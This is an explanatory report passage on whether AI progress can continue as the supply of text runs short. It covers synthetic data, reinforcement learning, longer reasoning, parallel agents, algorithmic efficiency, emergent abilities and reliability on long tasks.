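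Repeating good text may still be better than training on poor text once. Marion and colleagues (2023) got their best results from about a tenth of the Common Crawl text they started with, and adding the rest seemed to be no better than repeating that tenth. Villalobos and colleagues used this work for their quality adjustment.

A developer who has run out of text but has plenty of compute can also enlarge the model and keep the text fixed. Villalobos and colleagues estimated that this could improve the model by as much as another hundredfold increase in compute with enough text to match, after which the gains level off. In the Chinchilla formula, they level off because a larger model reduces only the loss caused by limited model size, not the loss caused by limited text. With 300 trillion tokens and the recommended 20 tokens per parameter, a model would have 15 trillion parameters, and its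 limited size would add only about 0.013 to the loss. The size of the gain depends on the formula's constants, which are uncertain. Enlarging the model without limit would give the same improvement as using about 80 times the compute with enough text to match under the corrected constants, but only about eight times under the original ones.

### Text from outside the public web

People have also written a lot of text that search engines cannot reach. Villalobos and colleagues estimated that social media platforms and messaging apps each hold about 1,000 trillion tokens. Adding both would bring the raw stock to roughly 3,000 trillion and delay exhaustion by about a year and a half. They doubted that developers could use much of it. Training on private messages would seriously violate users' privacy and probably lead to lawsuits. The text is also split among several competing companies and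 is probably of lower quality.

By their estimates, images and video would not fill the gap either. Other kinds of data, such as genome sequences, are far more plentiful, but it is unclear how much a language model could learn from them.

Paying people to write more would be very expensive. Ten million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours every day would produce about 70 trillion words in a year, an amount comparable to the raw contents of Common Crawl. Their wages would total hundreds of billions of dollars.

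Better selection could make the existing text go further, but Villalobos and colleagues expected modest gains. In one experiment they cite, discarding weak examples helped less than tripling the dataset would have, and in another it helped about as much as adding 20% more data. These results fall far short of the exponential improvement that Sorscher and colleagues derived for an idealised learner.

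### Text written by models

Developers can also prompt a model to write new passages, exercises or worked solutions, then train the next model on this synthetic text. The supply could be huge. Villalobos and colleagues cite a 2024 press report that OpenAI's systems were generating about 100 billion words a day. That rate would produce about 36.5 trillion words a year, close to their estimate of all the high-quality words in Common Crawl.

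Training on model-generated text can make models worse, a problem called model collapse. Shumailov and colleagues (2023) found that when each generation of a model is trained on the previous generation's output, the models lose information about the original human text, and their output becomes more uniform and less realistic.

Random sampling alone is enough to cause some of this loss. Suppose a fact appears in one human text in a million, and a model learns from a million texts. There is a 37% chance that none of them contains the fact. The model then cannot pass it on, so the fact is lost for good. If two of them contain it, the fact will be twice as common in the model's output as in human text. If each new model learns from a million texts by the one before it and reproduces the frequencies in them, the chance that the fact has disappeared rises to 53% after two generations and 84% after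 ten. Most rare facts gradually vanish, while a few become too common. Real models also make errors, which later generations can inherit.

This calculation assumes that each generation's output replaces the human text entirely. Developers can instead keep the human text and add synthetic text, which gives every generation another chance to learn what the previous one missed. Several teams have found that such mixtures reduce the damage, as does making the synthetic text more varied. Collapse is therefore a danger for developers who repeatedly train on unfiltered model output, but it does not rule out using synthetic text in general.

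Synthetic text works best where a computer can check it. If a model solves only one difficult mathematics problem in ten, a program that checks the answers can discard the failures and leave a training set of problems with correct answers. The checking program adds information that the model did not have. AlphaGeometry, a system for solving geometry problems, trained purely on synthetic data, and the game-playing program AlphaZero learned from games against itself. No comparable automatic check exists for whether a biography is accurate or an essay is well argued.

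The evidence for general pretraining is less encouraging. Data Stewards' *AI Summer, Data Winter*, a commentary on Stanford's 2026 AI Index, reports the Index's finding that mixing real and synthetic data can speed up training but does not beat training on high-quality real data. Training on synthetic data alone works only in narrower or smaller-scale settings. For now, synthetic text is a useful supplement, especially in mathematics and code, but its tokens can't be counted as equivalent to new human text.

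Data Stewards go further and suggest that what looks like exponential growth in capability may be approaching a "structural ceiling" because of limited data. That would follow only if developers had no other way to improve their models, and Villalobos and colleagues expected them to find one. They pointed out that leading laboratories had spent far more on compute than on data, and that a shortage would lead them to spend more on obtaining data and using it efficiently. This argument about incentives is reasonable, but it doesn't show that any particular method will work.

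### Whether scaling has reached its limits

In November 2026, a panel of 12 experts chaired by Michael Wooldridge of the University of Oxford published the third report of Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100). The panel credited scaling with the main advances in generative AI over the past five years. But "the scaling paradigm is running into data and compute constraints", according to the takeaways reproduced in Smith's *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream* (2026). Constantin, in *Stanford’s 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road* (2026), describes these constraints as a shortage of new, high-quality data and the excessive cost of compute for the most advanced models.

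Two months earlier, Yang Hongxia, a professor at the Hong Kong Polytechnic University and founder of InfiX.ai, had put it differently in a speech at a finance forum in Guangzhou, which the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *杨红霞：为什么“AI大力出奇迹”失效？* (2026). She said people talk less about the scaling law because the public text developers can collect from the internet has run out, not because the law has failed. If developers could keep adding good data, along with compute and parameters, she would still expect performance to grow predictably.

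The two accounts are compatible, because a scaling law can remain accurate even when there is no more data to add. Yang's claim that public text has run out is roughly right for the text that is easiest to obtain. Villalobos and colleagues estimated that Common Crawl holds about 130 trillion tokens. If 10% to 40% of them are usable, that leaves 13 to 52 trillion, and Qwen3's training set of 36 trillion already falls within this range. A good deal of text remains on pages outside Common Crawl, which are harder to collect. Those pages and repeated text make up most of the effective stock of 300 trillion tokens, which is about eight times Qwen3's training set.

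She proposes merging models. Organisations would train thousands of specialised models on their own high-quality data, and developers would combine these into a new general model. This could draw on private text without gathering it in one place, though the merged model would have to retain what each specialised model had learned.

The AI100 panel expects the next phase of AI progress to depend on better algorithms, smaller models and more time for models to reason before they answer. It did not conclude that progress is about to stop, and wrote that if the current pace continues, the next five years should be as surprising as the last five.

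## Sources of progress other than more text

Developers have kept improving models even though new text has become harder to find. Since late 2024, much of the improvement has come from reinforcement learning and models that reason at length before they answer. Developers also run many copies of a model at once and keep finding ways to train equally good models with less compute. How long these methods can sustain progress depends on how much each further doubling of effort adds.

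### Reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, trained models on about 53,000 mathematics problems with known answers. In their standard set-up, each training step uses 48 problems, and the model writes 16 attempts at each one, 768 in all. Each attempt can have up to 12,288 tokens of reasoning and 2,048 tokens of solution. A program compares each final answer with the known one and gives the attempt a reward, for example 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.

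The training program compares each attempt's reward with the average for all attempts at the same problem. If four of the 16 are right, the average reward is 0.25, so a right attempt is 0.75 above average and a wrong one is 0.25 below. The program adjusts the model's parameters to make the tokens in above-average attempts more probable and those in below-average attempts less probable. It then repeats the process with the adjusted model on other problems.

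The model learns only from problems it solves in some but not all of its 16 attempts, because if all are right or all are wrong, none scores above or below average. If it solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, it has only a 1.6% chance of solving it at least once in 16. Each attempt also yields little information, since as many as 14,000 tokens share a single grade, while pretraining corrects the model at every token.

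Khatri and colleagues found that the share of correct attempts follows an S-curve as compute grows. They wrote it as

*R* = *R*₀ + (*A* − *R*₀) / (1 + (*M*/*C*)ᴮ),

where *R*₀ is the starting success rate, *A* is the ceiling, *C* is the compute spent so far and *M* is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain. *B* sets how steep the curve is. It was about 2 for their best method in one comparison, and the table shows what the formula gives for that value.

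| Compute spent, relative to the midpoint | Share of the total gain achieved |
|---|---|
| One quarter | 6% |
| One half | 20% |
| Equal | 50% |
| Twice | 80% |
| Four times | 94% |
| Eight times | 98% |

Early on, doubling compute more than triples the gain, but the last doubling in the table adds only about four percentage points. The rapid early improvement may help explain why reinforcement learning achieved so much soon after developers began scaling it up.

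The study used over 400,000 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one specialised chip running for an hour), mostly on a model with 8 billion parameters. In the longest run, the researchers fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours, and it closely matched the results from the next 50,000. With their best method, they would expect the model to get at most about 61% of its attempts at held-out problems right, however long training continued. They estimated from repeated runs that this ceiling was uncertain by about 2 percentage points.

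Developers can raise the ceiling. With one method, using more precise arithmetic in the network's final layer raised it from 0.52 to 0.61, and allowing longer reasoning also increased it. A much larger model, Meta's Llama 4 Scout, had a far higher ceiling and outperformed the smaller model with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute. Many other popular adjustments mainly changed how fast a model approached its ceiling.

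It is hard to know in advance where a curve will flatten. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters and fitted its scores with both an S-curve and a logarithmic rule, which has no ceiling. The two fits were often nearly identical over the fitted range. The researchers then continued training to nearly twice the compute. The version trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the logarithmic rule, while the one trained on mathematics and code levelled off, as the S-curve predicted.

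Developers could also expand reinforcement learning at first without much more compute, because they had been using so little for it. Khatri and colleagues report that the Chinese company DeepSeek used 100,000 GPU-hours for reinforcement learning on its R1-Zero model, 3.75% of the compute it had used for pretraining. A tenfold increase would raise that to 37.5%, and another would make reinforcement learning use almost four times as much compute as pretraining. OpenAI had already increased its reinforcement learning compute more than tenfold between its reasoning models o1 and o3.

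### Why mathematics and programming benefit most

Khatri and colleagues' longest run had 7,400 steps. Even at 768 attempts per step, that comes to 5.7 million attempts to grade. A program can grade mathematics problems with known answers, and it can grade code by running tests. If the attempts were legal briefs and a lawyer spent ten minutes on each, grading them would take almost a million hours. Developers can have another model grade them instead, but reinforcement learning then rewards whatever that model scores highly, even when the score is wrong.

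Training on mathematics could still help with legal briefs if the skills carried over, but the evidence on this is mixed. When Cheng and colleagues trained the Qwen model and Google's Gemma 3 on the same 48,000 mathematics problems, both improved at mathematics, but on many other tasks one got better while the other got worse. Adding 5,000 programming problems made the Qwen model better at programming but did not improve it on every task.

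It is also unclear how much reinforcement learning teaches a model new abilities and how much it makes the model use abilities it already had. Cheng and colleagues found that training usually raised the success rate on a single attempt but often lowered the chance of at least one success in 1,024 attempts, especially in mathematics. This suggests that the model had become more reliable at some problems while losing solutions it used to find occasionally. But on BoxNet, a planning task that the original Qwen model rarely solved, training raised success on one attempt from 3.8% to 9.9% and success within 1,024 attempts from 34% to 51%.

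They also examined how the Qwen model solved 240 questions. After training, it used an average of 2.66 strategies per question, down from 3.24. About 13% of its answers used a strategy that the original model had not used in any of its 16 attempts at the same question. This is weak evidence of new abilities, because a strategy that the original model used 5% of the time would have a 44% chance of not appearing in 16 attempts. If reinforcement learning mostly strengthens existing abilities, its results depend on what the model learned in pretraining, and so partly on text.

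### Longer reasoning

A model that writes out its reasoning can use its earlier steps as input for later ones. It can split a problem into parts, check an intermediate result or abandon an approach that is not working. Without written reasoning, it has to answer with a fixed amount of computation per token.

In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, an essay from October 2025, Ord tried to separate the benefit of longer reasoning from the benefit of being trained to reason. He used Epoch AI's data on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic had trained with reinforcement learning, and on an earlier Claude model that he assumed was its starting point. For each test, he plotted the newer model's accuracy against the number of tokens it wrote, then compared the two models at the same length. He attributed the difference in accuracy at that length to training, and the rest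 of the newer model's gain to longer answers.

The tests were the hardest level of MATH, a set of competition problems; GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions; and a practice version of AIME, a qualifying exam for the US mathematics olympiad.

| Test | Gain at equal length (percentage points) | Further gain from longer reasoning | Share of total gain from longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
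| MATH, hardest level | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| Practice AIME | 4 | 45 | 92% |

On MATH, the longer answers used up to 30 times as many tokens, or about five doublings, so each doubling added roughly six points. This return is logarithmic, and Ord points out in Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* that such returns become S-curves on a chart with a wider range. He adds that making many attempts can produce a similar curve, so the shape alone doesn't show that a model is reasoning well.

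Ord is mainly concerned about cost. A company pays for training once and can spread the expense over all its users, but it pays for longer reasoning every time someone asks a question. In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), he concludes that reinforcement learning improves answers of a fixed length too little to drive AI progress. He expects more of the future gains to come from longer reasoning, so he expects slower progress than many people had assumed.

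Reinforcement learning also contributed to Ord's 82%, and so to more than 18% of the improvement, because the model had to be trained before it could make good use of 30 times as many tokens. The figures come from a single pair of models from one company, and Ord says that the more important comparison would be between successive generations of reasoning models. Companies don't publish enough for outsiders to make that comparison.

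Ryan Greenblatt replied to this argument in Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*. He points out that a model can cost more to run simply because it is doing larger tasks, which would also cost more if a person did them. Suppose a person charges $100 for a one-hour task and a model does it for $2. If a newer model does a ten-hour task for $20, its cost has risen tenfold but is still 2% of the person's price. If the ten-hour task costs $200 with the newer model, the cost has risen to 20% of the person's price, and a few more such increases would make the model more expensive than a person. Greenblatt would count only the second case as inference scaling.

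He suspects that most progress in 2025 was of the affordable kind. For tasks where answers are easy to check, he also expects a range in which extra compute still helps but at a worse rate, such as eight times the compute for a task twice as long. At that rate, a task ten times as long would take a thousand times the compute.

Greenblatt's distinction is right, but he illustrated it with made-up data, so it does not establish what happened in 2025. Ord used real measurements and compared models on the same questions, so larger tasks cannot explain the 30-fold increase he found. The two mostly address different issues. Ord measured what it takes to score higher on a fixed exam, while Greenblatt asks whether models can take on longer work at a stable fraction of the human cost. A commenter on Greenblatt's post suggested testing this directly by checking whether the cost of running models has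 been doubling faster than the length of the tasks they complete.

### Many agents at once

A developer can also run many copies of a model, or agents, at the same time instead of letting one reason for longer. In his October 2026 essay, Naam describes OpenAI's announcement that around 10,000 agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open problem in mathematics, in 88 hours, the equivalent of one agent working for about 100 years. He points out that the number of agents measures how much work OpenAI ran, not how much each additional agent contributed.

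Naam concludes that more agents are very useful for getting through many separate problems quickly but much less useful for solving harder ones. On hard problems, he finds the clearest evidence from larger teams shows logarithmic returns or worse, and that the gains may stop.

Simple probability shows how this can happen. If *N* agents work independently and each has a probability *p* of solving a problem, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ. When *p* is 1%, 100 agents have a 63% chance of solving it and 500 have a 99% chance, so adding more makes almost no difference. If a test contains equal numbers of problems that an agent solves one time in 10, one in 100, one in 1,000 and so on, each tenfold increase in agents makes roughly one more group solvable, and the score rises logarithmically. If a problem requires an idea that none of the agents can produce, *p* is zero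 and adding agents does not help. Someone also has to recognise the right answer among the wrong ones, which is easy only when a program can check it.

Agents that divide up the work or share what they learn could do better than this. In *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025), Epoch AI argues that many current teams of agents rely on elaborate written instructions to coordinate, and that developers will eventually train agents to cooperate. If so, experiments with today's teams could underestimate what later teams can do. This is a forecast. Naam agrees that better ways of dividing the work would change his conclusion, and says he would like more experimental data.

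The disagreement matters most for forecasts in which AI speeds up its own development. Naam cites a model by Eth and Davidson in which twice as many researchers write twice as many papers, and a 2026 paper by Chan and others in which doubling research labour makes software improve about 2.6 times as fast. Both assume far better returns than his evidence on hard problems supports. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* also argues that forecasters need to know how much research effort people can use at once, as well as how much is available. But slow returns to extra agents would not stop progress from other sources. The economist Noah Smith, who published Naam's essay, wrote that he was unsure how much the argument matters while the underlying models keep improving steadily.

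### The same result with less compute

Developers also get more out of each unit of compute. Researchers usually measure this by fixing a level of performance and tracking how much less compute it takes to reach it in later years. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, did this for AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. By 2019, training a classifier that performed as well took 44 times less compute, an improvement of about 1.7-fold a year. Under Moore's law, chips would have become 11 times more efficient over the same period, and the two gains multiply.

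The same calculation is harder for language models because developers change the method, the data and the amount of compute together. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, first combined the results of 179 models on 38 tests into a single scale of ability. They then modelled ability as

*ability* = *k* ln(*compute*) + *b*,

where *k* is the benefit of more compute and *b* is the quality of the training method and data. To estimate *k*, they used families of Llama models that Meta had trained in the same way but with different amounts of compute. The average was 0.168. For the leading models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year. To get the same improvement from compute alone, a developer would have to multiply it by e^(0.297/0.168), or about six. So the compute needed for a given level of ability fell about sixfold a year.

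Because ability depends on the logarithm of compute, a sixfold annual gain raises ability by only about 0.3 units a year. The leading models gained about 0.55 units a year in total. Compute growth of about 4.5-fold a year would account for the rest, close to the fivefold growth that Bengio and colleagues estimate. On these figures, slightly more than half of the progress came from better methods and data.

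The sixfold estimate is very uncertain, and Ho and colleagues give a range from no improvement to 50-fold a year. Most of the uncertainty comes from *k*. Estimating *k* from only the original Llama family gives fivefold, while using only Llama 3.1 gives 20-fold. More compute helped the Llama 3.1 models less, so under the formula better methods account for more of the general progress.

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, uses a simpler approach. For each of several scores on an index of AI tests, its author found the models that reached the score with less training compute than any earlier model, plotted their compute against their release dates, and fitted a line. The slope shows how fast the required compute fell. The median reduction was 16-fold a year, and a weighted average was about 60-fold. Some lines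 had only two or three points, and the estimates ranged from twofold to about 30,000-fold, with the highest pulling the average well above the median. Overall, the author expected a 20-fold reduction over the following year, with an 80% interval from twofold to 200-fold.

MIRI measured how quickly later developers catch up with a level of ability that others have already reached. Catching up is easier than reaching that level first, because later developers know it is possible and can train a small model on the output of a larger one. The measurement is therefore weaker evidence of how fast the best models will improve.

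In the comments on the full version of MIRI's post, one critic argued that the result depended on two models whose developers had used unusually large amounts of compute. The author removed both and got results of 16-fold and 44-fold, and the critic conceded the point. The critic's other objections are stronger. Later models may be better prepared for the tests, and many need less training compute because they use more for each answer. In that case, part of the measured saving is compute moved from training to use, as in Ord's argument.

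Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of about tenfold a year for all training, with an 80% range from twofold to 50-fold. The table shows how much the estimates depend on what the researchers measured.

| Estimate | What it covers | Yearly fall in the compute needed |
|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Image classification, 2012–2019 | 1.7-fold |
| Ho and others (2024) | Pretraining of language models, 2012–2023 | 3-fold |
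| Ho and colleagues (2025) | Leading language models on a common scale | 6-fold |
| Epoch AI | All training, including reinforcement learning | 10-fold |
| MIRI, median | Catching up with earlier models, 2023–2025 | 16-fold |
| MIRI, weighted average | Catching up with earlier models, 2023–2025 | about 60-fold |

The lower estimates agree fairly well. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists two more, of about threefold and fourfold a year, one of which is a guess by Amodei. The most defensible reading is that developers need several times less compute each year to get the same result. The higher figures apply mainly to catching up.

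Some of this progress may also depend on growth in compute. MIT FutureTech's *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI* reports that most of the innovations tested gave small gains, and that most of the total gain came from a few that help more as compute grows. According to Epoch AI's account, switching from an older network design to the transformer cut the compute needed by a factor of 6 in small experiments and by a factor of 26 in experiments with 30 times the compute. The researchers had to extrapolate across about five powers of ten to reach the size of modern models. If the result holds at that size, slower growth in compute would also slow the gains in efficiency.

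### How much of this counts as more data

If "data" means text for pretraining, more data explains little of the progress since late 2024. Ord's comparison assumes that both Claude models had the same pretraining, in which case none of the gains he measured came from additional pretraining text. Khatri and colleagues improved their models by training several times on the same 53,000 mathematics problems, a negligible amount of text beside the 36 trillion tokens used to pretrain Qwen3.

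The answer changes if practice tasks and model-written text count as data. A training run on practice tasks with 7,400 steps and 768 attempts per step can produce about 80 billion tokens, although the model learns only from problems on which some attempts succeed and others fail. Epoch AI suspects that most of what researchers call algorithmic progress comes from better data. A tenfold gain every year would make DeepSeek-V3 about a million times more efficient to train than GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier, yet their network designs are fairly similar. Over those years, developers moved from raw web pages to filtered and synthetic text aimed at the tasks they wanted models to do well. OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data, including practice environments for reinforcement learning.

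Training on another model's output can greatly reduce the compute needed. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, a small model that kept 97% of a larger model's abilities with 3% of the training compute. Researchers usually count the change that followed the Chinchilla results as an improvement in method, though it consisted of training smaller models on more text.

Data in this broad sense could therefore account for a large part of recent progress, though Epoch AI is not convinced that the figures support this. But most of these gains come from changing what the data contains, so they are not evidence that each additional practice task multiplies a model's ability. Khatri and colleagues measured returns to compute on a fixed set of problems and left the effect of adding more problems to future work.

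## How lower prediction error turns into test scores

A fall in prediction error can leave a test score flat, raise it steadily or make it jump, depending on the questions and the scoring. Chinchilla's loss was only about 0.05 lower than Gopher's, yet it scored more than seven points higher on MMLU. One reason is that the loss is an average over all tokens, most of which have little to do with any exam. Suppose the loss on one token in a hundred falls from 3 to 2 and nothing else changes. The average falls by 0.01, but the probability the model gives the correct token in those cases rises from 5% to 13.5%. If those tokens state facts or complete calculations, the exam score could rise a good deal.

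### Accuracy and the number of training examples

The most direct evidence on how test accuracy depends on data comes from models that work with images. *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues, 2024) compared how often each of 4,029 concepts, such as goldfish, abbeys and brushing teeth, appeared in the training data with how well 34 models handled it. Ten of the models were versions of CLIP, which matches pictures to descriptions, trained on collections of 3 million to 400 million captioned images. The other 24 generate images from text. A training example counted toward a concept's frequency only if the caption mentioned the concept and a separate tagging program found it in the picture.

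The researchers grouped the concepts by frequency and plotted each group's average result against the logarithm of frequency. The points lay close to a straight line, consistent with the logarithmic rule. If going from 100 examples of a concept to 1,000 adds ten percentage points to accuracy, going to 10,000 adds another ten, and going to 100,000 adds ten more. The pattern appeared in all 16 of their main plots, which covered recognising images, finding the picture that fits a caption, and an automatic rater's scores for how attractive generated images looked.

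Udandarao and colleagues checked whether models do better on common concepts only because the training data contains near-copies of the test pictures. They removed the 50 million images most similar to the tests from a collection of 200 million and tested a model trained on the rest. Its accuracy dropped substantially, but the logarithmic pattern remained. The pattern also appeared in models trained on 30 million artificial images and captions. The researchers then built a test from 290 of the rarest concepts, including eggnog and the wormsnake. Forty CLIP models scored up to 20 points lower on it than on ImageNet, though the gap was smaller for the more capable models.

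The logarithmic pattern contradicts exponential improvement with data. However, it comes from comparing common and rare concepts in the same collection, not from tracking one concept as developers add examples of it. Common concepts may be easier to recognise for reasons other than the number of examples. Averaging over groups also hides how far individual concepts are from the line.

The result probably also holds for language models on questions that depend on recall. Udandarao and colleagues cite earlier work that linked how often something appears in training text to how well language models answer questions and handle numbers. The result is a weaker guide to questions that a model can work out. A model that has learned to add can add two numbers that never appeared together in its training text. The result also comes from 34 image models, none of which could write out its reasoning before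 answering.

### Why some scores jump

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, described a different pattern on some tasks, where small models did no better than guessing and models above a certain size did well. They called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not, and concluded that nobody could predict such abilities by extrapolating from smaller models. If they are right, models could still make large improvements on some tasks even while their loss falls slowly.

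Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of these jumps come from the scoring rule. Suppose an answer has ten steps, each step is right with probability *p*, and the marker gives credit only if all ten are right. If errors are independent, the chance of credit is *p*¹⁰. A modest improvement at each step, from *p* = 0.8 to *p* = 0.95, then raises the chance of credit from 11% to 60%.

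If a model gets a step right with probability *p*, its loss on that step is −ln *p*. So *p* = e^(−loss), and the chance of getting ten steps right is e^(−10 × loss). The table starts with a model that gets each step right half the time, and assumes that each tenfold increase in data halves the loss on every step. This rate of improvement is a power law with an exponent of 0.30, close to Chinchilla's 0.28 for the part of the loss that data can remove.

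| Training data | Chance that a step is right | Average number of steps right, out of ten | Chance that all ten are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting amount | 50% | 5.0 | 0.1% |
| 10 times | 71% | 7.1 | 3% |
| 100 times | 84% | 8.4 | 18% |
| 1,000 times | 92% | 9.2 | 42% |
| 10,000 times | 96% | 9.6 | 65% |
| 100,000 times | 98% | 9.8 | 81% |

The score for individual steps rises steadily but more and more slowly, while the score for complete answers barely rises at first, then climbs steeply, then slows again. The first tenfold increase in data multiplies the last column by 32, which could be mistaken for exponential growth, but the next multiplies it by less than six and the one after that by 2.4. A score of this kind never grows exponentially with data, even in its steepest part, because each equal proportional gain takes more data than the last.

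Small tests make the early plateau look flatter than it is. On a test with 100 questions, a model that succeeds 0.1% of the time has about a 90% chance of scoring zero.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation on four GPT-3 models, ranging from 350 million to 175 billion parameters. The models multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit ones. Performance on the longer answers seemed to jump with model size when the researchers marked each answer right or wrong, but it improved smoothly when they counted how many digits of the same answers needed correcting. Using more test questions, they found that even the smallest model did better than chance.

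They also examined BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests behind many claims of emergence. More than 92% of the claimed jumps appeared under just two of its 39 scoring rules. One rule requires an exact match with the correct answer, and the other gives credit on a multiple-choice question only if the model rates the right option as most probable. For Google's LaMDA models, the jumps disappeared when they switched to the Brier score, which gives partial credit by measuring how far a model's stated probabilities are from the truth.

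Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that errors on different tokens are not independent. A more serious problem for their explanation is that some jumps remain when the scoring rule changes. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues tested models at different stages of training on MMLU and a similar exam, C-Eval. Performance began to improve only after the pretraining loss fell below a threshold. They found this threshold whether they measured accuracy, the probability of the right option or the Brier score.

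Other results also point to real thresholds. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, describes cases in which models that differ only in their random starting values split into two groups, one much better at a task than the other. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how models work internally, concludes that the scoring rule explains some reported jumps but not all. Researchers have also seen abrupt changes during a single training run, both in the loss on individual examples and in the model's internal representations.

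A jump can also come from a change in how people use a model. Bengio and colleagues give the example of adding large numbers, where performance rose sharply once people prompted models to work step by step. They report that researchers still disagree about how predictable such jumps are.

The scoring rule accounts for many of the jumps that first attracted attention, and the rest seem to reflect real changes in the models. Neither kind of jump is evidence of exponential growth, because a test score has a maximum. All-or-nothing marking is still valid, since a sum with four correct digits out of five is wrong, and for anyone who needs the right answer the ability does appear suddenly.

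### How small gains add up over long tasks

All-or-nothing marking makes progress hard to see while models are poor at each step. Once they are good at each step, it has the opposite effect, and tiny gains can greatly extend the length of task a model can finish. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, set out the argument. Assume that each step is right with the same probability *p*, that errors are independent, and that one mistake ruins the task. The chance of completing *H* steps is then *pᴴ*. Setting this equal to a required success rate *s* and taking logarithms gives

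*H* = ln *s* / ln *p*.

For a 50% success rate and *p* = 0.99, *H* is ln 0.5 / ln 0.99, or 69 steps. With *p* = 0.999, it is 693. Raising accuracy on each step by 0.9 percentage points therefore lets the model complete tasks ten times as long. In the next table, the error rate halves with each row.

| Chance that a step is right | Gain over the previous row (percentage points) | Steps completed half the time |
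|---|---|---|
| 90% | – | 7 |
| 95% | 5 | 14 |
| 97.5% | 2.5 | 27 |
| 98.75% | 1.25 | 55 |
| 99.375% | 0.625 | 111 |

Each time the error rate halves, the gain in the middle column shrinks by half, while the task length doubles. When errors are rare, *H* is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate, so halving the error rate doubles *H* even if scores on a short test barely change. If developers can halve the error rate at regular intervals, the length of task their models complete grows exponentially.

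This is the best argument for reconciling slow scaling laws with talk of exponential progress, but it does not make progress exponential in data. *H* equals ln 2 divided by the loss on each step. If that loss falls as *D*^(−0.30), as in the ten-step example, *H* grows as *D*^0.30, a power law in which doubling task length takes ten times the data. With training sets growing 2.5-fold a year, task length would double about every two and a half years. Kwa, West and colleagues at the research organisation METR measured a doubling time of about seven months in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). Nobody knows whether errors on real tasks follow the exponent assumed here, but if they do, most of the growth came from something other than more text.

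Sinha and colleagues also tested how models behave over many steps. They gave each model a dictionary of common five-letter words, each assigned a whole number between −99 and 99. At each turn the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task needs no planning or outside knowledge, so failures come from carrying out the steps. Almost all the models made virtually no mistakes on the first step. Yet even the best one, a Qwen3 model with 32 billion parameters answering without written reasoning, had less than a 50% chance of having made no mistakes by the 15th turn. Larger models lasted much longer than smaller ones, even though both were almost perfect at the start.

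A separate test let models reason at length and measured how many numbers they could add up in one go with a success rate of at least 80%. GPT-5 managed 2,176 steps, Claude Sonnet 4 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If errors were independent, GPT-5 would have been right on about 99.99% of steps and Gemini on about 99.81%. Most exams would not reveal that difference, but it corresponds to GPT-5 completing tasks 18 times as long as Gemini's.

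### Where the independence assumption fails

In the running-total experiment, a model's mistakes made further mistakes more likely. Sinha and colleagues replaced some of a model's earlier answers with wrong ones and measured its accuracy at turn 100. The more errors they inserted, the less accurate the model was, even though each new step was as easy as before. One likely reason is that language models learn to continue text in the way it began, even when it is full of errors. Larger models still had this problem, but the Qwen3 models that reason before answering did not, even when every earlier answer was wrong.

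A model can also do better on real tasks than the formula predicts, since it may notice a mistake and correct it. Sinha and colleagues did not count such corrections in their experiment, and they say that success on their task is necessary but not sufficient for long real-world work. The steps in a software project also vary widely in difficulty, and the model has to plan them itself.

The simple formula does not exactly fit METR's measurements on real tasks. If steps succeeded or failed independently, a model's 50% horizon would be ln 0.5 / ln 0.8, or about 3.1, times as long as its 80% horizon. Kwa and colleagues found it was four to six times as long, so models were less reliable on moderately short tasks than the formula predicts from their 50% horizons.

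Ord had proposed the simple model for AI agents in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). Under this model, an agent has the same chance of failing in each further minute of a task, measured in human working time, just as a radioactive atom has a constant chance of decaying. He withdrew the idea in February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, after an analysis by Fergus Hamilton suggested that agents become less likely to fail the longer they have been working.

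Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that the new conclusion does not follow either. Suppose an agent gets each step right 99.9% of the time in half of all tasks, and 90% of the time in the other half. About 33% of attempts fail in the first ten steps. Of the attempts that remain, 18% fail in the next ten steps, and 8% of those still left fail in the ten after that. The failure rate seems to fall as the work goes on because most attempts at the hard tasks fail early, but it is constant within every task.

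Running the same task several times can help separate the two explanations. Suppose an agent succeeds in half of its attempts at tasks of a certain length. If the tasks are equally hard, two attempts at the same task will both succeed 25% of the time. If the agent always solves half the tasks and never solves the rest, both attempts will succeed 50% of the time. Zhao applied this idea to METR's records and found no clear case of the failure rate falling as a task went on. For five leading models in METR's older dataset, the rate appeared to rise. In the newer dataset, that result disappeared when Zhao used only tasks that METR had timed with real people. These findings depend on assumptions that the data cannot confirm, including that task difficulty is distributed the same way at every length.

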